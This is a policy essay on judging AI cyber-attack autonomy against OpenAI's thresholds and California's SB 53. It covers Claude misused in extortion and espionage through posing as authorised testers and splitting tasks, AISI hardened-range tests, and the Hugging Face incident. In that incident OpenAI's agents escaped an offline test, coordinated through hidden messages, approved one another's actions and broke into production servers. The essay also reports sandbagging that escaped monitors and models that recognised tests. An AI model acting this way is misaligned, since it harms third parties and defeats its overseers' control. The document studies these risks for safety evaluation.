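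The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency produced a score automatically, and separate lenders decided whether to offer loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lenders drew strongly on it, even though they made the final decision.

California has a comparable rule in the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making, which were approved in the same month as SB 53. Under these regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A California court interpreting "meaningful" in SB 53 could reasonably consult this definition, although it doesn't govern that law.

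These rules help exclude an operator who clicks without reading. They don't help with a competent gang leader, who would pass every part of the test because he understands the attack and has full authority over it. The drafters had in mind reviewers who might correct a mistake in favour of the person affected, and had no reason to consider one trying to hurt that person. The rules also concern a company's own decisions, so the company can train its reviewers and keep records of their work. An AI developer may have logs of a criminal's approvals if he used its servers, but it will have none if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer.

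### Human control of weapons

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon will hit, doesn't really control the weapon. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention the following year, and have long disagreed about how much control to require. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires systems that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

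People in this debate have considered factors that a count of approvals would miss. An operator might approve a shot with too little time to think, or without knowing how the weapon behaves in a crowded street. A commander might exercise real control without approving each shot, by limiting the area and duration of an attack beforehand. This suggests that the extortionist who gives only a goal could have some meaningful control if his original instructions set strict limits, such as a named victim and a ban on destroying data.

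The comparison fails because people who demand human control of weapons want soldiers to obey the laws of war and somebody to be held responsible when they don't. More control over a weapon should therefore mean less unlawful harm. An extortionist's control may make the harm worse, as the expert's refusals did in the eight-stage example. His control also makes him more blameworthy, but that doesn't help a developer decide how dangerous the model is.

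### Possible repairs

No developer or legislature appears to have published a fix specifically for this objection. Ideas already in use suggest several possible fixes, but each has a weakness.

One option is to count decision points and treat an operation as autonomous if a human made, for example, at most two decisions after setting the goal. This would include the version with two approvals but exclude the version with eight, even though the operator added no technical skill in either. The count is also easy to manipulate, because software could bundle eight approvals into one click or add fifty trivial questions.

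Under a rule based on the model's share of the work, the result would depend on how work is measured. Suppose the model runs 9,900 commands in 10 hours, while the operator runs 100 commands and spends 30 hours on the campaign. The model accounts for 99 percent of the commands but only 25 percent of the hours.

A better criterion would be whether the human adds skill. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is already similar, since it depends on a model helping people with only basic training. For cyber, testers could use a novice as the operator, or a program that always answers "yes". This would immediately show when human approval is only a token. But the test would miss a model that needs an expert's judgement three times in a month, and it would be difficult to apply after a real attack, when investigators may not know who the operator was or how much that person understood.

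Human time per target would capture the concern about scale behind High. A gang that needs only ten minutes of human attention per victim can attack a great many companies, whether those minutes go to approvals or technical work. But state hackers who spend six months supervising one attack on a power grid would look harmless by this measure.

For High, a threshold that combines the user's skill and time would work well. A model could qualify if a novice, with its help, regularly breaks into reasonably hardened networks while spending less than an hour on each target. For Critical, testers could report whether the model succeeded alone and, if not, how many hints it needed from an expert and of what kind. This would distinguish a model that needed two hints from one that failed after two hundred.

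SB 53 needs a different fix because its clause applies to conduct. Legislators could define meaningful oversight to exclude uninformed approval, much as the European guidelines do. To also cover the competent gang leader, they would have to drop the oversight condition for deliberate crimes or restore the assistance language they removed in September 2025. They could also adopt the committee's phrase, "minimal or no human prompting". That would cover the goal-only version and probably the one with two approvals, but developers could still argue that an operator who answers eight questions from a model has done more than minimal prompting.

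## AI-run espionage and extortion campaigns since 2025, judged by the thresholds

Attackers don't publish records of which steps they approved, so anyone judging a real operation against the thresholds has to rely on what an AI developer or security company saw. Anthropic has described two campaigns from 2025 in enough detail to attempt this. In one, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In the other, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage.

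OpenAI's thresholds don't bind Anthropic, and California had not yet enacted SB 53 when these campaigns took place. The grades therefore show only how the wording would apply to such cases, not whether anyone broke a rule.

### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) labels the criminal GTG-2002. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data. Anthropic puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It doesn't report whether anyone paid.

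The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods, his rules for ranking targets and a false claim that he was an authorised security tester. Within those instructions, according to Anthropic, Claude decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to frame the demands. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for.

Anthropic does not count the human decision points or estimate Claude's share of the work. It provides a sample of the operator's requests, which it labels as simulated, in which he supplies access details, turns off requests for confirmation and tells Claude to move on to the next victim when it finishes. If the real requests were similar, he had deliberately removed most of his approvals. But Anthropic also describes Claude as giving "real-time assistance" and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests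 that he was following them as they happened.

The only failures Anthropic mentions are some early attempts to disguise malicious software, after which Claude came up with alternatives.

| Stage | What happened | Evidence for High | Evidence for Critical | Free of human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and reconnaissance | Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems; the operator set the priorities | Good | Little | Unclear |
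| Entry | Claude helped during live break-ins | Some | Little | Probably not |
| Spreading | Claude collected passwords and advised on gaining permissions | Some | Little | Probably not |
| Taking | Claude extracted and organised the data | Good | Little | Unclear |
| Using | Claude calculated ransoms and wrote the notes | Good | Little | Unclear |

The best argument for High is that one person did what would normally take a team, which is close to what OpenAI means by removing a bottleneck. The main doubt is that some of the 17 victims may not have been "reasonably hardened", since the operator attacked whatever his scans showed to be vulnerable. The case for Critical is very weak, because he supplied much of the strategy and the methods were mostly familiar.

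### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a better-organised attacker, GTG-1002. The group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

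The group had written software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It then collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

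Humans chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision on what data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In the announcement, Anthropic applied the same figure to "the campaign", which is a larger claim because a campaign also includes picking the victims and building the attack software. Anthropic says it looked at the pace of activity and the number and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it weighed a single human decision against many automated requests.

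How autonomous an operation appears depends heavily on the measure used. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours, and a human then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At the midpoints of those ranges, the human contributes about 4 percent of the time but makes the only decision about whether to break in.

Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

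| Stage | What happened | Evidence for High | Evidence for Critical | Free of human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Humans chose them | None | None | No |
| Reconnaissance | Claude worked almost alone, on several targets at once | Good | Little | Probably |
| Entry | Claude found flaws and wrote exploits; a human approved their use | Good | Little | No |
| Spreading | Claude tested stolen passwords; humans authorised access to sensitive systems | Good | Little | No |
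| Taking | Claude searched and sorted the data; a human approved what to remove | Good | Little | No |
| Using | Other teams apparently took over the access | None | None | No sign of it |

The espionage campaign is better evidence than the extortion campaign that the High threshold has been met. Its targets included government agencies and large technology companies, which are presumably at least reasonably hardened, and an operation can meet the High threshold even if humans approve some steps. But most of the 30 attacks seem to have failed, and Anthropic doesn't describe the defences of the organisations that were breached.

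Critical again fits poorly. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its own software tracked each attack and controlled when it moved to the next phase. OpenAI allows a model to use tools in a test, so the software doesn't count against High. But if programmers wrote the order of attack into the software, Claude didn't devise that part of the strategy.

Whether the SB 53 clause covers the campaign depends on whether a spy's supervision counts as human oversight. On the plain reading it does, so the approvals at entry and removal would probably put the campaign outside the clause.

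### What Claude could have done alone, and what damage it did

Both reports are reasonable evidence of what Claude did. They reveal much less about what it could have done by itself.

The spies may have kept requiring human approval out of caution rather than because Claude needed help. But Anthropic writes that the group had to carefully validate all of Claude's claimed results. That takes skill, and is hard to reconcile with an operator who skims a report for ten minutes and clicks "approve".

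Some of the errors would have been harmless to the operation even without a human. If a made-up password fails, the software can try the next one. A false claim to have found secret documents is more serious, because a model working alone might stop there and report success. I would guess that the model could have succeeded without human help, but less often. Nobody has published a test that repeats the campaign with a program answering "yes" in place of the operators.

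As far as anyone has reported, the damage in the extortion case was far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of that amount. Recovery costs can far exceed a ransom, but a single break-in would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage to cross the threshold. Even if a court treated the whole month as one incident, the average loss per victim would have had to be about $59 million. Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries.

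Any trade secrets stolen in the espionage campaign might count as lost property, but Anthropic names no victims and puts no value on what the group took.

### Doubts about the autonomy claims

Security researchers criticised the espionage report within days. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. He also faulted Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, file names and other traces that let defenders look for the same attacker.

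Tentler's objection has become weaker. Anthropic's explanation was that the group disguised its requests as security testing, and a criminal gang is now known to have done the same. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that Sophos, a security company, recovered instructions in which the gang told its AI agents that its break-ins were authorised tests. The agents went on to gain high-level control of some victims' networks. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

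Beaumont's point about novelty counts against Critical's operation condition, but hardly against High, which covers routine attacks.

The missing indicators are harder to excuse, because without them nobody outside Anthropic could check much of the report. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the critics directly. The day after publication, it did correct its announcement, changing the claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators for several newer groups, which resolves the complaint only for those cases.

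### What a developer can see

Only the developer has records of what its customers asked for, what the model did in response and how long each step took. These records are good evidence about the stages of an operation that ran through its service.

An AI company can't see conversations between gang members, work they did by hand or what another company's model contributed. The gang that Sophos investigated used models from Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and the coding tool Cursor. Each company would have seen only part of the operation, so any estimate it made of its own model's share could have been badly wrong.

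Anthropic also has mixed incentives. A frightening report can make its model look powerful and its security team look good, but an embarrassing one could drive away customers. It's hard to know which way this biases any particular number, but the descriptions do seem to shift. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying of the 2025 extortion campaign that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, to show how much further the spies had gone, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign.

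Both descriptions are defensible, because Claude took part in every stage and a human was directing it. Applying a threshold that uses the phrase "end-to-end" requires evidence that distinguishes Claude's role from the human's.

Investigators working from the victim's network have the opposite problem, since they see the commands but not who wrote them. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) reports that Bitdefender, another security company, tried to work this out from timing. After a command failed, a replacement arrived within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender inferred that a model was handling the retries while a person chose each next step, which is reasonable but unproven.

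### Campaigns of 2026

The school attack encrypted 37 machines in September 2026, and its division of labour was typical of the year. In the Aur0ra ransomware case that Sophos investigated, humans handled the break-in and the final release of the ransomware, while agents did most of the work in between, mapping networks, searching for passwords and moving between machines. Three of the victims whose networks the agents came to control later appeared on the gang's leak site. One operator told an agent to stop using an easily detected method and try stealthier ones, which took a small amount of expert judgement.

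Anthropic reports more automation in its September 2026 account. A criminal group that it suspects is part of the extortion collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The group also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all the work.

A Russian espionage group used Claude to build its tools, run its phishing and rebuild any malware that security products detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. According to Anthropic, a human still made each targeting decision.

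A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and the work continued while the operators were away. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several in a major security product in its own laboratory. This is strong evidence that Claude meets the exploit condition for High. It could even be relevant to the exploit condition for Critical, but Anthropic doesn't show whether Claude could do the same across many critical systems, or how much the operators steered it.

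Other companies have claimed to find attacks with no human involvement. In July 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, announced "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model, which it called JADEPUFFER. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), however, described the attacker as exploiting a known flaw to get in and using the model for the rest. An internet-facing system with an old, unpatched flaw is also a doubtful example of a reasonably hardened target. JADEPUFFER may therefore fit the oversight condition in SB 53 better than it fits the High threshold.

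Google made a similar claim in November. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google found an attacker's server running software that read security updates, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked systems that had not installed them, all without needing human intervention. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* adds that, according to Google, such tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed. The case is stronger evidence for High than for Critical, whose exploit condition requires zero-days, because the software exploited flaws that already had published fixes.

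Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without approval. Symantec captured it with a decoy that recorded the instructions but never carried them out. The case therefore shows what the criminals hoped the agent would do but little about whether it worked, which makes it weaker evidence than an actual attack.

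| Case | High | Critical | Free of human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters suspects, 200 customers | Strong evidence | Little | Partly |
| Russian espionage group | Strong evidence | Little | Partly |
| Chinese-speaking group | Strong evidence, through exploits | Possible but unproven | Partly |
| Aur0ra | Fairly strong evidence | Little | No |
| UK school attack | Some evidence | Little | No |
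| JADEPUFFER | Some evidence, against a weak target | Little | Probably |
| Google's exposed server | Fairly strong evidence, through exploits | Little | Probably |

None of the accounts puts the damage from a single incident near $1 billion. The thefts from software providers are the most likely to cause that much damage, because one break-in exposes many customers at once. If 200 customers each lost $5 million, the total would reach the $1 billion minimum, and lawyers could reasonably call it one incident.

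The ShinyHunters cases also show why counting only unsupervised attacks could be a mistake. In another theft from a software provider, a criminal took data from thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic says Claude mostly helped him understand the systems and build tools. It concludes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and notes that humans directed every step of several of the most serious compromises.

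### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminal involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

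The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, they left messages for one another in a shared software service, used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, and looked for answers there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 10 and 13 July the agents used publicly available login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, gain administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, and download four private code repositories.

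The agents therefore performed every stage, from choosing the target to taking the data. This is strong evidence for OpenAI's High threshold under both of the examples OpenAI gives. It is also better evidence for the operation condition of the Critical threshold than any of the criminal campaigns provide, because nobody supplied a strategy or named the victim, and the newly found flaws count as novel.

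There are two reasons to doubt that the intrusion met the Critical threshold. The credentials were public, which makes it harder to call the target hardened. Many agents also pooled what they had learned in separate test runs, so the intrusion doesn't show what one agent could have done, although an attacker could presumably run many agents too. OpenAI doesn't appear to have rated the research model Critical.

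OpenAI writes that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", but its staff had some warning. One team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, linked it to the test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, they took the shared service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

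Any supervision these people provided wouldn't be meaningful oversight on any plausible reading of SB 53. They didn't understand what the agents were doing, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI says its monitors for model reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but they weren't running on this test. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

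One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems. It continued after another agent, not a human, gave approval by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anyone who judged oversight by counting approvals in a log would have to check who gave them.

The agents' lack of criminal intent probably doesn't matter under the clause. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That might help against an accusation of theft, but the clause's test for a cyberattack doesn't include intent. The intrusion also fits a separate part of California's definition, which covers models evading their developer's control and has no oversight condition.

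This case is better documented than the criminal ones. Hugging Face published its own account, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

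The intrusion is not a catastrophe under SB 53 because it does not meet the damage requirement. The agents obtained limited internal data, nobody was hurt, and no published estimate of the loss is close to $1 billion.

The law's definition concerns foreseeable risks, though, and the intrusion changes what a developer can foresee. Before July 2026, a company might have argued that its agents were unlikely to attack a third party during a test. It would now have to explain why a similar attack couldn't do far more damage, for example by deleting, rather than copying, data that thousands of businesses depended on.

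## Testing whether a model can run a whole cyber operation

After a real attack, it's hard to tell whether the humans stepped in because the model needed them. Evaluators avoid this problem by testing the model without human help. They build or choose a target, give the model tools and a goal, and record what it does and how far it gets. How much the test shows about whether the model meets a threshold depends on the target.

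### From single skills to whole operations

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, each set on a single prepared system. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

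Such exercises test one skill at a time, but in a full operation the risk of failure compounds with each step, as in the earlier eight-stage example. If a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes the whole attack in about 19 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it finishes in about 52 percent. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only rough, but a high score on isolated exercises still doesn't prove that a model can complete an operation.

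Exploit benchmarks use real software. Testers usually give the model a known flaw in a program such as a web browser, and the model has to turn it into a working exploit. In a harder version, the model also has to find the flaw.

Only a cyber range requires the model to chain the stages of an intrusion together, and some ranges are much better defended than others.

| Test | Evidence for High | Evidence for Critical |
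|---|---|---|
| Isolated exercise | Weak | Very weak |
| Exploiting known flaws in real software | Good for exploitation, none for discovery | Weak, because the flaws aren't zero-days |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Strong | Strong for the exploit condition, if the model succeeds against many hardened systems |
| Range with few defences | Fairly weak, because the target isn't reasonably hardened | Very weak |
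| Hardened range | Strong | Strong for the operation condition, if the methods are novel |

### AISI's 32-step range

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has a standard set of hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

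Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

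Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent with three successes and about 26 to 88 percent with six. The results are much better evidence that these models can complete the range than that one does so more reliably than the other.

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks much of the defensive software that companies use. Models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI also gives the model initial access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access.

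OpenAI's operation example for High requires reasonably hardened targets, so a model could finish all 32 steps without showing that it meets that example. Finishing them would show that the model can keep an attack going from one stage to the next, which the isolated exercises can't show.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI based Astra's rating on automated benchmarks, work supervised by its own experts, and outside testing by Irregular. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this evidence in more detail than the announcement two days earlier.

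One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. But the benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, so a model that succeeded in half its attempts would still get full credit for about 97 percent of the flaws.

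OpenAI also suspected contamination, which occurs when a model has seen benchmark material during training and can remember answers instead of working them out. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had given it, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one. Recalling published flaws would be useful to a criminal attacking an out-of-date browser, but it's poor evidence that Astra could exploit a new flaw.

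OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code on these targets much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while using far fewer tokens. It also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits, which contamination can't easily explain. But the new version still covers only one piece of software, and the original ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixes it. Apart from the two new discoveries, the results mainly concern exploitation.

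Another internal test covers more kinds of software. It has 22 targets modelled on components that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra succeeded against ten targets and Sol against one.

The most important evidence comes from the expert-led assessments. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task. The announcement did not make clear how much the experts had helped. According to the system card, they supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or influencing the direction of Astra's research.

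Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. This request was, strictly speaking, a human intervention, but the experts changed the target without telling Astra how to attack it, so it does little to weaken the claim that Astra did the technical work alone.

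On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement says Astra combined several flaws into one chain, but the system card says it found several and used one to complete the exploit. Either counts as a working zero-day exploit, but a chain of several flaws would be more impressive.

Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

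This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular may set a higher bar for "fully hardened" than OpenAI does for "hardened". Internet access may also explain the difference, since OpenAI let Astra use the web, while Irregular's models had no public internet access. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened" precisely enough to settle the matter.

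### The gap between an exploit and an operation

Most of this evidence supports the exploit condition for Critical. Astra wrote working zero-day exploits against real, well-defended software with very little human involvement. The evidence is weakest on the requirement that it can do so in "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI's detailed examples cover only one browser and one operating system. Browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended programs in wide use, so it's reasonable to expect Astra to succeed against other hardened systems, but the failures Irregular reported are a reason for some caution.

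There was much less evidence in September for the operation condition, which requires a model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. In the system card's cyber section, OpenAI reports no attack by Astra on a complete simulated company. The closest result is from Irregular's tests of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average. OpenAI doesn't show that those scenarios involved hardened targets or new strategies.

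An exploit test can't show whether a model can run a whole operation, so evaluators have to test the model on one. Suppose a model is trying to steal a shipping company's customer records and has written a perfect browser exploit. It still has to get a suitable employee to open the malicious page, find its way from that employee's computer to the records, and copy them before anyone notices. It might fail at any of these steps. A model that can't write exploits, on the other hand, might still steal the same records with a leaked password.

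### Zero Energy, the hardened range

AISI published such a test on 1 December 2026, three months after the designation. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a new range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers deliberately did not build in a route for the attacker to find. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review its design.

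Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section. It started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and AISI gave it the objective but no hints.

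| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The article adds that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

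The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the findings supported OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the Critical threshold, because the models could devise and carry out new attack strategies on their own.

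Zero Energy is the best published evidence that a model meets the operation condition, because nobody gave the models a strategy and they had to do original research to succeed. It's also strong evidence for High. GPT-6 Astra's median cost is close to the $500 per target in the invented criminal group example, so computing costs wouldn't stop such a group from repeating an attack like this many times.

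The evidence is weaker on whether the attack was end-to-end. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The researchers, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describe this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The test also ended when the model obtained an administrator's credential, so the model didn't have to find, remove or use valuable data. AISI plans to test future models from starting points both inside and outside the network.

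The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's. AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. The lack of monitoring matters because evading detection is one of Astra's weaker skills. In Irregular's isolated challenges, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time at evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51 percent, and 100 percent of the time at network attacks.

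The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that many real companies have worse security than the simulated one. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, according to Help Net Security. This claim is more relevant to High than to Critical because it concerns ordinary companies.

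AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy can't be used to answer critics who want a threshold based on assistance. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

If a model completes a cyber range fairly, it can do so under those conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more time, different tools or another attempt.

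A test with few attempts can miss a dangerous ability by chance. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Evaluators who ran ten attempts might report that it couldn't complete the range, even though a gang that ran it against 100 similar companies would break into about ten.

Token budgets also affect results. In AISI's collection of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 could not reliably complete one of the six longest when testers limited it to 2.5 million tokens. When they removed the limit, it succeeded every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have stopped at least half of its runs.

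A model sometimes fails a test for a reason unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. In April 2026, Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that tests attacks on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part that simulated ordinary office systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer's assessment based on the earlier failure would have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

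A model might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the later model showed more signs of recognising when it is in a test, which makes a surprisingly low score harder to trust.

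GPT-5.6 Sol shows how misleading a failure could be. It failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, yet *OpenAI lần đầu cảnh báo mô hình AI ở mức nguy cấp*, a Vietnamese news report from August, describes Sol and an unreleased model as having together broken into Hugging Face in July. The conditions were different, but a company reassured by failure on a range like Zero Energy would have missed a danger that had already become real.

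### Precautionary designation

OpenAI responds to this uncertainty by applying a threshold's safeguards before it has proof that a model has reached the threshold. It did this in August, when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra.

The case for acting early depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose unnecessary precautions would cost a developer $200 million in delays, while releasing a Critical model without them would cause $5 billion in expected damage that the precautions would have prevented. The precautions are then worthwhile if the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + 5), or about 4 percent, so the developer doesn't need to think the model has probably crossed the threshold.

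Testing a capable model can also be dangerous. During one test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that waited for the results before isolating and monitoring the model might discover what it can do only after a real break-in. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection and separately monitored the models to keep them inside the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

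"Cannot rule out" has no obvious limit. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, so a very cautious developer could apply the phrase to almost any capable model, while a less cautious one could run a few short tests and declare the danger ruled out. The developer also bears the delay itself, whereas other people would suffer most of the damage from a mistake, so it has a reason to be less cautious.

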